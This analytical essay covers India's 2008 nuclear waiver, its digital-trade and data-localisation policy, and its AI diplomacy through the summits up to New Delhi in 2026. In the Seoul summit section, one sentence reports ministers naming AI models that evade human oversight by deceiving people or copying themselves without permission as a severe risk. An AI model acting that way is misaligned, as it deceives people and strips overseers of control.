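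American law still generally barred nuclear exports to countries that, like India, did not put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, let the president waive this and other requirements after certifying that seven conditions had been met. The conditions, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, included a credible separation plan, an IAEA safeguards agreement and a consensus decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The waiver would end if India tested another nuclear device. The act also called for India's help in isolating Iran, which hurt the Indian government politically at home.

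The bilateral treaty is known as the 123 Agreement, after the section of American law that requires one. According to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), the agreement lasts 40 years and does not affect either country's military programme. India accepted permanent safeguards on its nuclear imports from the United States. It also received advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, or extract the plutonium after use, provided that India built a special plant under inspection and the two governments agreed on procedures. The United States repeated an earlier promise to help India build a fuel reserve and to look for other sellers if supplies failed.

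The agreement does not mention nuclear tests. Either government may end it on a year's notice, but both must consider whether the events that led to this resulted from a changed security environment or similar actions by other states. This wording was plainly meant to cover an Indian test in response to a Chinese or Pakistani one. The United States may still stop cooperating after consultations, and may ask for its equipment and fuel back if it pays compensation. Indian ministers could therefore say that India had not given up the right to test, while American officials could tell Congress that a test would end the trade.

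The safeguards agreement with the IAEA nearly brought down the Indian government. Singh's coalition depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal and held up the talks for months. When Singh announced in July 2008 that India would take the text to the IAEA's board, the Left withdrew its support. Opposition members waved bundles of banknotes in the chamber and alleged bribery before the confidence vote on 22 July, which the government survived by 275 votes to 256. The board approved the agreement on 1 August.

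The deal next needed the approval of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where any of the 45 members could block it. Several wanted the exemption to end automatically if India conducted a nuclear test, and to exclude technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two ways to make bomb material. After an inconclusive meeting in August, the group met again in Vienna in September. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating the country's existing policies, and several governments said it had persuaded them. According to Pacific Forum (2019), Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised text by the end of the second day, but Austria and Ireland still objected, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. They dropped their objections on 6 September.

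The Congressional Research Service observes that Mukherjee's statement contained no new commitment. That same week, a spokesman for his party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its interests required it. American pressure probably did more than the statement to secure the exemption. In the final text, reproduced in *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (Chellaney, 2008), the exemption is "based on" India's commitments, including the moratorium. A test would not end the exemption automatically, but members would meet to decide what to do.

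Congress approved the 123 Agreement within four weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008.

| Subject | What India gave | What India received | What India kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Inspections at 14 of 22 by 2014, and at every future civilian reactor | The right to buy foreign reactors and parts for inspected sites | Eight power reactors and two breeders without inspections |
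| Fuel | Permanent safeguards on civilian facilities and imports | Access to the world uranium market, and American support for a fuel reserve | Its own uranium, for any purpose |
| Reprocessing | A promise to build a separate plant under inspection | Advance American consent to reprocess | Most of its existing reprocessing outside safeguards |
| Weapons | The testing moratorium, the closure of CIRUS, and support for a treaty ending production of bomb material | Trade without any demand to disarm | Its arsenal, and the legal freedom to test at the risk of losing the trade |
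| Trade rules | Adherence to the NSG's guidelines | Consultation when the guidelines change, without a vote | Its place outside the NPT |

### Objections at home and abroad

The Left worried less about reactors than about the deal tying Indian foreign policy to Washington's. It had some evidence for this, since India voted against Iran at the IAEA in September 2005 and February 2006, while the deal was under negotiation. The government replied that an American statute could not bind India, and Bush said on signing the Hyde Act that he would treat its foreign policy passages as advice. Later events mostly support the government's view. India bought Russian air-defence missiles in 2018 and a great deal of Russian oil after 2022, both despite American objections. It did stop buying Iranian oil in 2019, but Washington had threatened financial sanctions, which it could have done without any nuclear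 deal.

The BJP feared that a voluntary moratorium on testing would become a condition of trade, which would let foreigners cap India's arsenal. Supporters of the deal answered that India could still test, and that it had faced penalties for testing before 2008 too, such as the sanctions of 1998. But India now has more to lose by testing, because it has a uranium trade. The BJP had said it would try to renegotiate the deal, but it has governed India since 2014 and has kept the deal. Evidently the party's leaders decided that greater freedom to test was not worth giving up the trade.

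Several retired heads of India's nuclear establishment, including P. K. Iyengar and Homi Sethna, opposed the deal on technical grounds. They feared that inspectors would hamper research on breeder reactors, which India was counting on to stretch its scarce uranium and eventually to use its plentiful thorium. They also disliked accepting permanent inspections in return for fuel supplies that foreign governments might interrupt. Anil Kakodkar, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, said publicly in early 2006 that the breeders had to stay off the civilian list, and they did. India's prototype breeder was due in 2010 and was still unfinished in 2025, but inspectors cannot have caused the delay, since they had no access to the reactor.

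The objection that the inspections are permanent is harder to answer. The Indian government secured a line in the safeguards agreement allowing it to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. Kakodkar described these measures as unspecified sovereign actions. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that the agreement's specific rules on termination would override this general language. On that reading, India would have no right to remove its reactors from inspection even if its suppliers stopped providing fuel. The United States took much the same position.

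Some scientists also wanted more tests. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped run the 1998 tests, said the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its planned yield. The government denied it. If Santhanam was right, the moratorium is a greater disadvantage to India than its supporters admit, because India would be relying on a weapon it had never tested successfully.

Non-proliferation specialists thought India had received far too much. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the suppliers' decision a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that the decision violated the NPT and that Washington had strong-armed six governments into accepting it. The technical objection was that inspecting part of a programme proves little about the rest. The Congressional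 Research Service (2006) explained, while Congress was considering the matter, that only comprehensive safeguards had until then counted as enough assurance that nuclear trade would not help a country make bombs. India could follow every rule at its civilian reactors and still use imported fuel there to free its own uranium for weapons, as Subrahmanyam had recommended.

Supporters replied that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that India already had the bomb. The size of India's arsenal does little to settle the argument. The Swedish institute SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan went from about 60 to 170 over the same years without an exemption, which suggests that the rivalry between the two countries mattered more than imported uranium. The deal may still have made it easier for India to expand its arsenal.

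Critics had a stronger case about the precedent. Pakistan and Israel both wanted similar treatment and did not get it, so the rules did not collapse. But China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an old contract covered them, and governments that had just exempted India were in a weak position to object. Since 2009 Pakistan has also blocked negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end production of bomb material, partly because of the Indian deal. Without that treaty, India's promise to support it has not required India to limit its own production.

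### Plenty of uranium, few foreign reactors

The French company Areva quickly supplied 300 tonnes of uranium under a December 2008 agreement, and Russia and Kazakhstan signed their own supply agreements early in 2009. Indian reactors ran at about 50% of capacity in 2008–09 and about 80% four years later. New Indian mines also helped, but the timing and size of the recovery make it the clearest benefit of the nuclear deal.

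India has continued to add uranium suppliers. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) describes a contract signed in March 2026 under which Cameco, a Canadian company, will deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate (about 8,500 tonnes of uranium) between 2027 and 2035 for an estimated 2.6 billion Canadian dollars. In July, Australia completed the arrangements for its exports, twelve years after the two governments signed an agreement on them. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan signed a new contract with India in the autumn. A long-term arrangement with Uzbekistan is also expected, according to World Nuclear News' *India and Uzbekistan eye uranium deal as ties grow* (2026).

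India's nuclear capacity has nearly tripled since 2006, but the growth has been disappointing, because Indian officials had once talked of 20 gigawatts by 2020. India had 15 reactors in 2006, with a capacity of 3.04 gigawatts. It now has 24, with 8.78 gigawatts, and nine more under construction will add 7.5, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). Most of the new reactors are Indian designs. The only foreign ones to start up since the deal are two Russian units at Kudankulam, on the southern coast, which Russia was already building in 2005. Four more Russian units there account for over half the capacity under construction.

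American companies have built no reactors in India, although India told Washington in September 2008 that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts' worth. Areva's plan for up to six French reactors has not produced any either. High costs are part of the reason, since both the American and French designs ran far over budget elsewhere.

Much of the rest was India's own doing. In 2010 parliament passed a liability law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover damages from its suppliers after an accident. Politicians remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and few wanted to protect foreign companies from such claims. In most countries the operator alone is liable. Suppliers would not accept an open-ended risk, so hardly any would sell India the reactors it had won the right to buy. American, French and Russian officials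 all complained about the law.

Parliament replaced that law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also ended the state's monopoly on nuclear power. Under the new act, an operator can claim against a supplier only if their contract provides for it or the supplier caused harm intentionally, as Indian Infrastructure's *A New Approach* explains. Private companies may build and run plants and enrich uranium up to a limit that the government will set, but the state keeps the most sensitive work. The government's draft rules, published in August 2026, would require a foreign design to have approval from its home regulator and a reactor already operating somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026).

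India's official targets are 22 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2031–32 and 100 by 2047, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in ANI's *India's Nuclear Ambitions* (2026). To meet even the first target, India would have to add more capacity in about five years than it has added in the past twenty.

### The groups India joined and the one it could not

The waiver let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no say in the rules for selling them. In 2010 President Obama backed India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to three other groups that coordinate export controls. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers missiles and drones, in June 2016. It joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, in December 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, in January 2018. The United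 States cited these memberships in 2018 when it eased licensing for many high-technology exports to India.

All three groups admit members by consensus, so a single member government can keep a country out. Italy held up India's entry to the missile group during a dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen, and dropped its objection when the dispute eased. China could not block India because it belongs to none of the three.

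China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has blocked India's application there since 2016. It argues that countries should join the NPT before they join the group, or at least that the group should agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty. Such criteria would help Pakistan, which has also applied. India replies that France took part in the group for years before it joined the NPT in 1992. This is a good answer to the claim that membership requires the treaty, but it does not help India much, because China can veto its entry regardless. In June 2026 India was still collecting expressions of support, most recently from Slovakia, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

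Being outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group has hurt India. In 2011 the group decided that its members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT parties in good standing. India had received its exemption less than three years earlier and could not stop the group from narrowing what it could buy. As a member, India could block such changes and Pakistan's entry, and the latter is presumably one reason China has vetoed India's membership.

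### What the exception was worth

Supporters of the deal conclude that exceptions go to countries with capability and powerful friends. India's history fits this, but a bomb alone was clearly not enough, because Pakistan tested its bombs in the same month as India and got no exemption. Pakistan lacked India's market and its appeal to Washington as a counterweight to China. The head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, had also sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

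Critics conclude instead that India accepted a better place in a hierarchy it used to condemn and became dependent on the states at the top. They are largely right about the hierarchy. The waiver opens with an endorsement of the "widest possible implementation" of the NPT. India now chooses which of its sites inspectors may visit, much as the five nuclear-weapon states do, but those states can later withdraw a site, while India has agreed to permanent inspections at the sites it chose. Trivedi had wanted inspectors at the nuclear powers' plants too. By 2006 India was asking only for treatment closer to that of the nuclear powers, and its success did not help any other excluded country.

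The argument that the exception left India dependent on foreign suppliers is weaker. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, complains that Washington kept the legal right to suspend its consent to reprocessing, and that its assurances of restraint mean little while it has that right. That is true of the United States, but India buys from several countries, and Russia agreed in 2009 to keep supplying fuel even if its nuclear agreement with India ended. India also hopes to replace imported uranium with its own thorium. Reevely (2026), in *India wants to buy less Canadian uranium. Canada’s nuclear lab is helping*, describes one fuel India is considering, which a Chicago company is developing with help from the national laboratory of Canada, a country that cut off nuclear supplies to India after the 1974 test. The fuel would combine thorium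 with a more enriched kind of uranium that India does not produce commercially, so at first it might only replace one import with another.

Another Indian nuclear test would show how dependent the country has become on foreign suppliers. The Hyde Act would end the American waiver, and New Zealand has declared that it would consider the suppliers' exemption void. The suppliers' group could order a general cut-off only by consensus, which Russia might well block, but each government could still stop its own exports. India would probably lose its Canadian and Australian uranium and keep some of the rest.

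## The case for keeping control of data and digital rules

The 2008 exception let India buy from nuclear suppliers, but India had no part in writing the suppliers' rules, and they later tightened those rules without its consent. Indian officials have tried to avoid the same position in digital trade. They argue that a country should write its own data laws before it makes promises to other countries about what those laws will contain. Trade agreements are hard to leave, and in 2019 India had not decided whether to make companies store data locally, share it with Indian rivals or pay new taxes on it. Signing early could have ruled out policies that parliament had not yet debated.

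The argument has an obvious weakness, since a government can always say its laws are unfinished. A fair test is whether India became more willing to sign after it wrote those laws.

### The refusal at Osaka

Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister, launched the Osaka Track at the G20 summit in June 2019. He wanted international rules that would let data move freely across borders, with protections for privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The Japan Times (2019) reported that 24 countries signed the Osaka Track statement and that India, Indonesia and South Africa were "conspicuously" absent.

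The statement itself would not have obliged India to let any data leave the country. In the text published by Global Affairs Canada (2019), the signatories launched a process of "international policy discussions" and backed negotiations on electronic commerce among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A group of members had announced those negotiations in Davos that January, and 78 had joined by the summit. India objected mainly to what those negotiations might produce.

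Indian officials gave several reasons for keeping control of data and digital rules. Vijay Gokhale, then the foreign secretary, told reporters in Osaka that data was a new form of wealth, that any rules had to consider developing countries' needs, and that the WTO was the place to discuss them. The commerce ministry's draft e-commerce policy had already described Indians' data as a national asset that the government holds in trust. In 2020, Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, told other G20 ministers that many countries, including India, were still preparing their rules on data protection and e-commerce.

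Some Indian businesses had a commercial interest in this position. Mukesh Ambani, whose company Reliance owns the country's largest mobile network, called in January 2019 for a movement against "data colonisation". The phrase has much the same appeal as "nuclear apartheid", but Reliance also stood to gain if the government restrained its American competitors.

Gokhale insisted on the WTO, which normally makes rules by consensus and so gives India a veto. The Osaka signatories were also promoting talks that included only some WTO members. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reported that India, South Africa and Indonesia saw the Osaka Track as an attempt to legitimise those talks. India feared that a group led by rich countries would write the rules and present them as the global standard.

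India's objection to the forum explains its refusal to sign the Osaka Declaration better than data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. Swarajya's *India Stands Firm On Data Localisation, Refuses To Sign Osaka Declaration* presents the refusal as a defence of localisation, but China signed the declaration, as *G20 Osaka Track* from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner records. China already had much stricter localisation rules than India, so a government could evidently sign and still keep its data at home.

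China had also joined the e-commerce negotiations, where it could resist rules it disliked. Palit (2019) thought India should have done something similar, and warned that by staying away it was losing the chance to shape rules in its favour. The worry was reasonable at the time, but India's absence has hurt it less than Palit expected. The United States withdrew its support for strong rules on data flows in October 2023, and the negotiators left them out of their 2024 text. India avoided the rules it feared without having to bargain against them, mostly because the United States changed its position.

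### Duties on downloads

India's other long dispute at the WTO is over the 1998 moratorium, in which members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. India complains that it could tax films, music and software when they crossed the border on discs, but not when they arrived as downloads. Daily Excelsior's *WTO talks conclude; no consensus on extension of e-commerce duty moratorium* cites estimates that the moratorium could cost developing countries about $10 billion a year in tariffs, and India more than $500 million.

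The sum is small compared with the roughly $200 billion a year that India earns from exporting software services. Other countries might tax those exports in return, depending on what they count as a transmission. India already charges its ordinary sales tax on digital services from abroad. A customs duty would add the power to tax foreign products more heavily than Indian ones, and would give India something to bargain with.

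Before 2026, India had repeatedly threatened to end the moratorium and then accepted another extension. It opposed renewal going into that year's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. On 27 March it offered not to block a two-year extension in exchange for a concession elsewhere in the talks, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that the United States wanted a permanent or at least long extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years.

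Accounts differ on how far India moved. The Wire's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock and Exposes Deep Fault Lines* lists India among the countries opposing a long extension of the moratorium. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), from the US trade negotiator's office, announced that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030 and that only Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The WTO has 166 members, so on this account India gave way. The office had a motive to make Brazil and Turkey look isolated, but no obvious reason to protect India. The moratorium lapsed at the end of March, for the first time since 1998, leaving India free to charge duties without having cast the deciding veto.

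### From a copy of everything to a list

In April 2018 India's central bank made the country's first major localisation rule of this period, giving payment companies six months to store their data on Indian payments only in India. It wanted its supervisors to have unrestricted access to the data. The bank later explained that companies could process a payment abroad if they brought the data back within a day and deleted the foreign copy. For international payments, they could keep a copy of the foreign part of the transaction abroad. In 2021 the bank enforced the rule by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers until they complied. It lifted the last of these bans in August 2022.

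In July 2018, a committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed much broader requirements. Its draft privacy bill would have made companies keep at least one copy of all personal data in India, and process data that the government deemed "critical" only in India. The version the government took to parliament in 2019 dropped the copying requirement for ordinary personal data but kept it for sensitive kinds, such as health and financial records. The government withdrew that bill in 2022.

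The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no general requirement to store data in India. George and Kishore (2026), in *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts*, explain that companies may send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there, and that it had not restricted any as of August 2026. But the act leaves stricter rules for particular industries in place, so it did not change the central bank's payments order.

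The rules that the government issued under the act in November 2025 restored part of the old requirement. CNBC-TV18's *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025) reported that large companies must keep certain categories of personal data, chosen by the government, in India. The restriction applies to "significant data fiduciaries", which the government designates based on the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. It also covers traffic data, or records of how the personal data moved, according to Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. The provisions on transfers are due to take effect in May 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*.

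India's data localisation rules have loosened a great deal for ordinary companies, but not for payments. The 2018 draft covered nearly every company and all personal data, whereas the present rules require local storage only where the government has named both the company and the kind of data. The government kept most of its own power, since it can restrict data transfers to a country or add a category of data without going back to parliament. A foreign company therefore can't tell from the act what it will have to store in India in five years.

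### Who gains from local storage

Companies object that localisation makes them pay for servers they do not need, which hurts small firms more than Google or Amazon. In 2014 ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated that localisation across the whole economy would cost India about 0.8% of its GDP. The estimate assumed a far broader requirement than India has adopted, so it is stronger evidence against the 2018 draft than against the current rules.

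Supporters reply that local storage brings data centres to India. *India-US trade deal* (Surabhi, 2026) mentions "huge investments" in Indian data centres, but these came even though the general storage requirement never became law, so investors seem to have had other reasons. India would also lose more than most countries if others adopted the same requirement, because its outsourcing companies make their money by processing foreigners' data. Srikrishna's draft let the government exempt such data from the Indian rules, but foreign governments would have no duty to offer a similar exemption.

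Civil liberties groups worry more about the Indian state. Indian officials can order the interception of private communications without a judge's approval, and the 2023 act lets the government exempt its agencies from most of the law. Srikrishna warned that a similar exemption in the 2019 bill could turn India into an "Orwellian state". On this view, moving data to India protects Indians from foreign companies but leaves them more exposed to their own government.

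Local storage does little about two fair complaints that its supporters usually raise: data in the United States is open to American surveillance, and Indian police can wait many months for evidence held by American companies. Since 2018, American law has let US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it, including on an Amazon server in Mumbai. American law can also forbid those companies to give the contents of messages to foreign police, even when the server is in India. An agreement with the United States on access to evidence, like Britain's, would help Indian police more. The payments order is easier to defend, because the central bank already licenses the companies concerned and has a specific reason to inspect their records.

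### What India has signed since

India has meanwhile negotiated digital rules with its largest Western trading partners, one at a time.

| Subject | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | In force since July | Provisional text, expected to take effect in early 2027 | Framework from February, interim deal unsigned |
| Sending data abroad | No commitment, but a duty to consult if India makes one to another country | Each side sets its own rules, with a review within five years | Left to a later agreement |
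| Localisation | No ban | No ban | Under discussion |
| Source code | No forced disclosure, with exceptions for regulators | No forced disclosure, with exceptions for regulators | Left to a later agreement |
| Duties on electronic transmissions | No ban | No ban | Left to a later agreement |

Trade Notes' *India-UK CETA* calls the digital trade chapter in India's agreement with Britain the most ambitious that India had agreed to. India's earlier agreement with the United Arab Emirates mostly promised that the parties would "endeavour" to do things. Mukherjee (2025), in *India-UK CETA*, notes that the British one often uses "shall". But the firm promises concern matters such as electronic contracts and source code, and the law firm JSA (2025) finds that the agreement leaves room for localisation rules such as the central bank's.

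George and Kishore warn against attributing all the caution to India. Britain's own privacy law limits data transfers to countries that Britain has not approved, which include India. The EU has similar restrictions, which may be why the data clause in *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, suits both sides. The clause lets each side adopt whatever safeguards it "deems appropriate", including rules on sending personal data abroad.

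The duty to consult Britain could matter more. If India accepts rules on data flows or localisation in another agreement, Britain can call for talks on adding similar ones to its own. Kushe (2025) argues in *Did India Concede Future Flexibility in the India-UK Trade Deal?* that this could constrain India when it negotiates with others. India would not have to agree to anything in those talks, but Britain would ask for whatever India had conceded to the United States, which makes conceding riskier.

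India has given up the most on source code, the text of a program as its developers write it. It has promised not to demand access to British or European companies' code as a condition of letting them sell software in India. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, objects that the EU agreement lets regulators see code only once an investigation is under way, although they may need to test a risky AI system before anyone uses it. The EU agreement also lacks the British agreement's explicit reference to "algorithmic accountability".

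The European text is more permissive than Kushe suggests. Regulators and the official bodies that certify products may require access to code as a condition of sale, for "inspection or examination", if they are enforcing a law with a legitimate purpose. A footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those purposes. The agreement does not make companies keep logs of what their systems did, as Kushe says, but it does not stop India from requiring logs in its own law. How much India has lost depends largely on whether it passes AI rules that call for code inspections.

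The United States has asked India for further concessions on digital trade. In February 2026 the White House announced that India would remove its digital services taxes and negotiate rules banning duties on electronic transmissions. The Week's *From ‘certain pulses’ to ‘digital services tax’* (2026) preserved the wording. India had already repealed its two special taxes on foreign digital companies. The White House soon deleted the claims about taxes and duties, The Edge Singapore reported. The agreed text, the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), commits the two countries to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and leaves the rules to a later agreement.

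India may find these rules harder to postpone than the European ones, because the same statement promises more trade in the advanced chips India wants for AI. In June the two governments were still discussing localisation and digital taxes, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026). In November American trade officials met several Indian ministries in Delhi to discuss AI and other subjects. Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026) quotes an Indian official who said the meetings were not part of the formal trade negotiations. The economist Biswajit Dhar told the paper that such informal talks decide what the formal ones will cover.

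India became more willing to sign once it had a data protection act, so its complaint about unfinished law in 2019 was at least partly sincere. But it has not promised any of these partners that data may flow freely, although its act allows this by default. Jitin Prasada, a junior commerce minister, told parliament in December 2025 that the government had taken a "cautious approach" to localisation in the British agreement, and that later reviews would keep its commitments in line with India's data rules (Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*). The government seems to care less about restricting data now than about being free to restrict it later. Its position on nuclear testing is similar, as it has held no tests since 1998 but refuses to sign the treaty that would forbid them.

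## The case for wider access to AI

India needs chips and models to use its data, and control over data rules does not provide them. The country hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of global data centre capacity, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing. Indians who argue for wider access regard this kind of concentration as the main injustice in AI. They want countries to cooperate on spreading compute, data and models before cooperating on restricting them.

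A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, own the strongest AI models, and everyone else rents access from them. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Supporters of wider access fear that limits on AI development now would keep the current leaders ahead and everyone else dependent on them. Ghose made a similar argument in 1996, when she said the nuclear test ban would preserve the nuclear powers' lead.

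The fear is reasonable when it concerns chip controls, which fall on countries that are behind. It is less reasonable for a cap on the largest training runs, which only the leaders would hit at first. Countries below the cap could keep catching up. India might still object, because it would be promising now to stop at a level it hopes to reach later.

Indian officials call their remedy "democratising AI". The phrase can mean letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, or sharing the decisions about it. The government uses it to mean the first two. It wants AI to be "accessible, affordable and usable", with access extending to computing power, datasets and models as well as finished applications. In a white paper summarised by Upstox, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office complains that access is concentrated among "a few global firms and urban hubs".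 That criticism applies to Bengaluru as well as California, and the government subsidises computing time to widen access within India. The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, adds openness to the definition, so that users do not get locked into one supplier.

Indian officials and their domestic critics disagree most about who should share in decisions about AI. Officials want India to have more say among governments. An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald argued that citizens should have power over AI too, and cited India's Right to Information Act and the public audits of its welfare schemes as models. Wider access alone would not give citizens that power, because a government could give every student cheap computing time without letting anyone question how the police use facial recognition.

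### From Bletchley to Paris

India has taken part in the international AI summits from the start. In November 2023 Britain gathered 28 countries, including India, and the EU at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. They agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the strongest models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, though most of the text was about safety. According to ThePrint (2023), Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, told the meeting that India viewed AI in terms of openness, safety, trust and accountability.

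A smaller group then met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies, but not India. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). It is unclear whether the hosts left India out or India stayed away, and India was in the middle of a general election when the Seoul summit met. Either way, India had reason to notice that the summits divided their guests into two classes, since it objects to dividing states that way.

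India signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), along with 26 other countries and the EU. Of the summit texts India has endorsed, it is the most specific about frontier risk. The ministers named two severe dangers: models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit.

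Between Bletchley and Seoul, India also tried to widen the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments and experts collaborate on research into responsible AI. India hosted the partnership's annual summit in Delhi in December 2023 and was its lead chair in 2024. In July 2024, the members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include India. In February 2025, Prime Minister Modi was still asking for the partnership to become "truly global in nature", according to StratNews Global's *Global Partnership For AI Should Be More Inclusive Of The Global South*.

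Modi made that request in Paris, where he and President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired the AI Action Summit. According to Business Standard, he told delegates that governance should manage risks but is "also about ensuring access to all, especially the Global South". The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) reported that he also offered to share India's experience with public digital systems and announced that India would host the next summit.

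India, China and more than 50 other countries signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American government disliked the prospect of regulation, while the British government complained that the text offered too little on global governance and national security. The statement contained no thresholds of the kind ministers had planned in Seoul. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) found that the summit sidelined discussion of AI's risks. India shares responsibility for that as co-chair, although the French hosts chose the theme of action and the new American government was openly hostile to talk of safety.

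### What countries endorsed in New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. The summits' changing names broadly reflect a change in emphasis, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), at the think tank Carnegie India, trace "From Safety to Impact". At least 20 heads of state and government came, including Macron and Brazil's President Lula, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). The public had far more access than at earlier summits, but attendees noticed fewer senior policymakers.

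The New Delhi Declaration came out the day after the summit ended. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations endorsing it, including the United States and China. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Israel and Iran. Pakistan and South Africa are missing, and so are Nigeria and Turkey, which had endorsed the Bletchley text.

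Getting so many rivals to endorse one declaration is an achievement, but it was easier because the declaration requires so little of them. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, but the declaration doesn't specify how much money or compute anyone should provide, or by when.

Its main product on access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. Harvard's Ash Center says the New Delhi Declaration's signatories endorsed the charter, but they only "take note" of it, as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note" in UN documents means neither approval nor disapproval. The declaration is not a UN document, but diplomats know the convention.

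The charter came from the working group on democratising AI resources, one of seven at the summit. India, Egypt and Kenya led the group, and more than 30 countries took part. The group's stated aims included promoting AI resources as "global public goods", a phrase that does not appear in the declaration. Saurabh Garg, the Indian civil servant who chaired the group, says in an interview (Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, 2026) that its members started from what developing countries lacked rather than from the positions of the leading AI powers.

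The group's other product is MAITRI, a platform named after the Hindi word for friendship. Countries with spare compute, datasets, models or expertise would list what they could offer, and countries without them could see what was available and how to get it. If it works, a university in Nairobi, for example, would not have to build everything from scratch. But the platform would depend on donors, and the declaration does not name it.

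The working group on safe and trusted AI produced the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt. In the declaration, the heading for this subject became "Secure and Trusted AI". The text under it endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention catastrophic harm, thresholds or frontier models. The words "safety" and "risk" appear nowhere in the declaration. The Trump administration had objected to both as themes for AI policy, so leaving them out may have been necessary to get its endorsement.

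AI companies made separate promises, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* quotes him calling them voluntary. Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket joined the big international developers, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in different languages and cultural settings.

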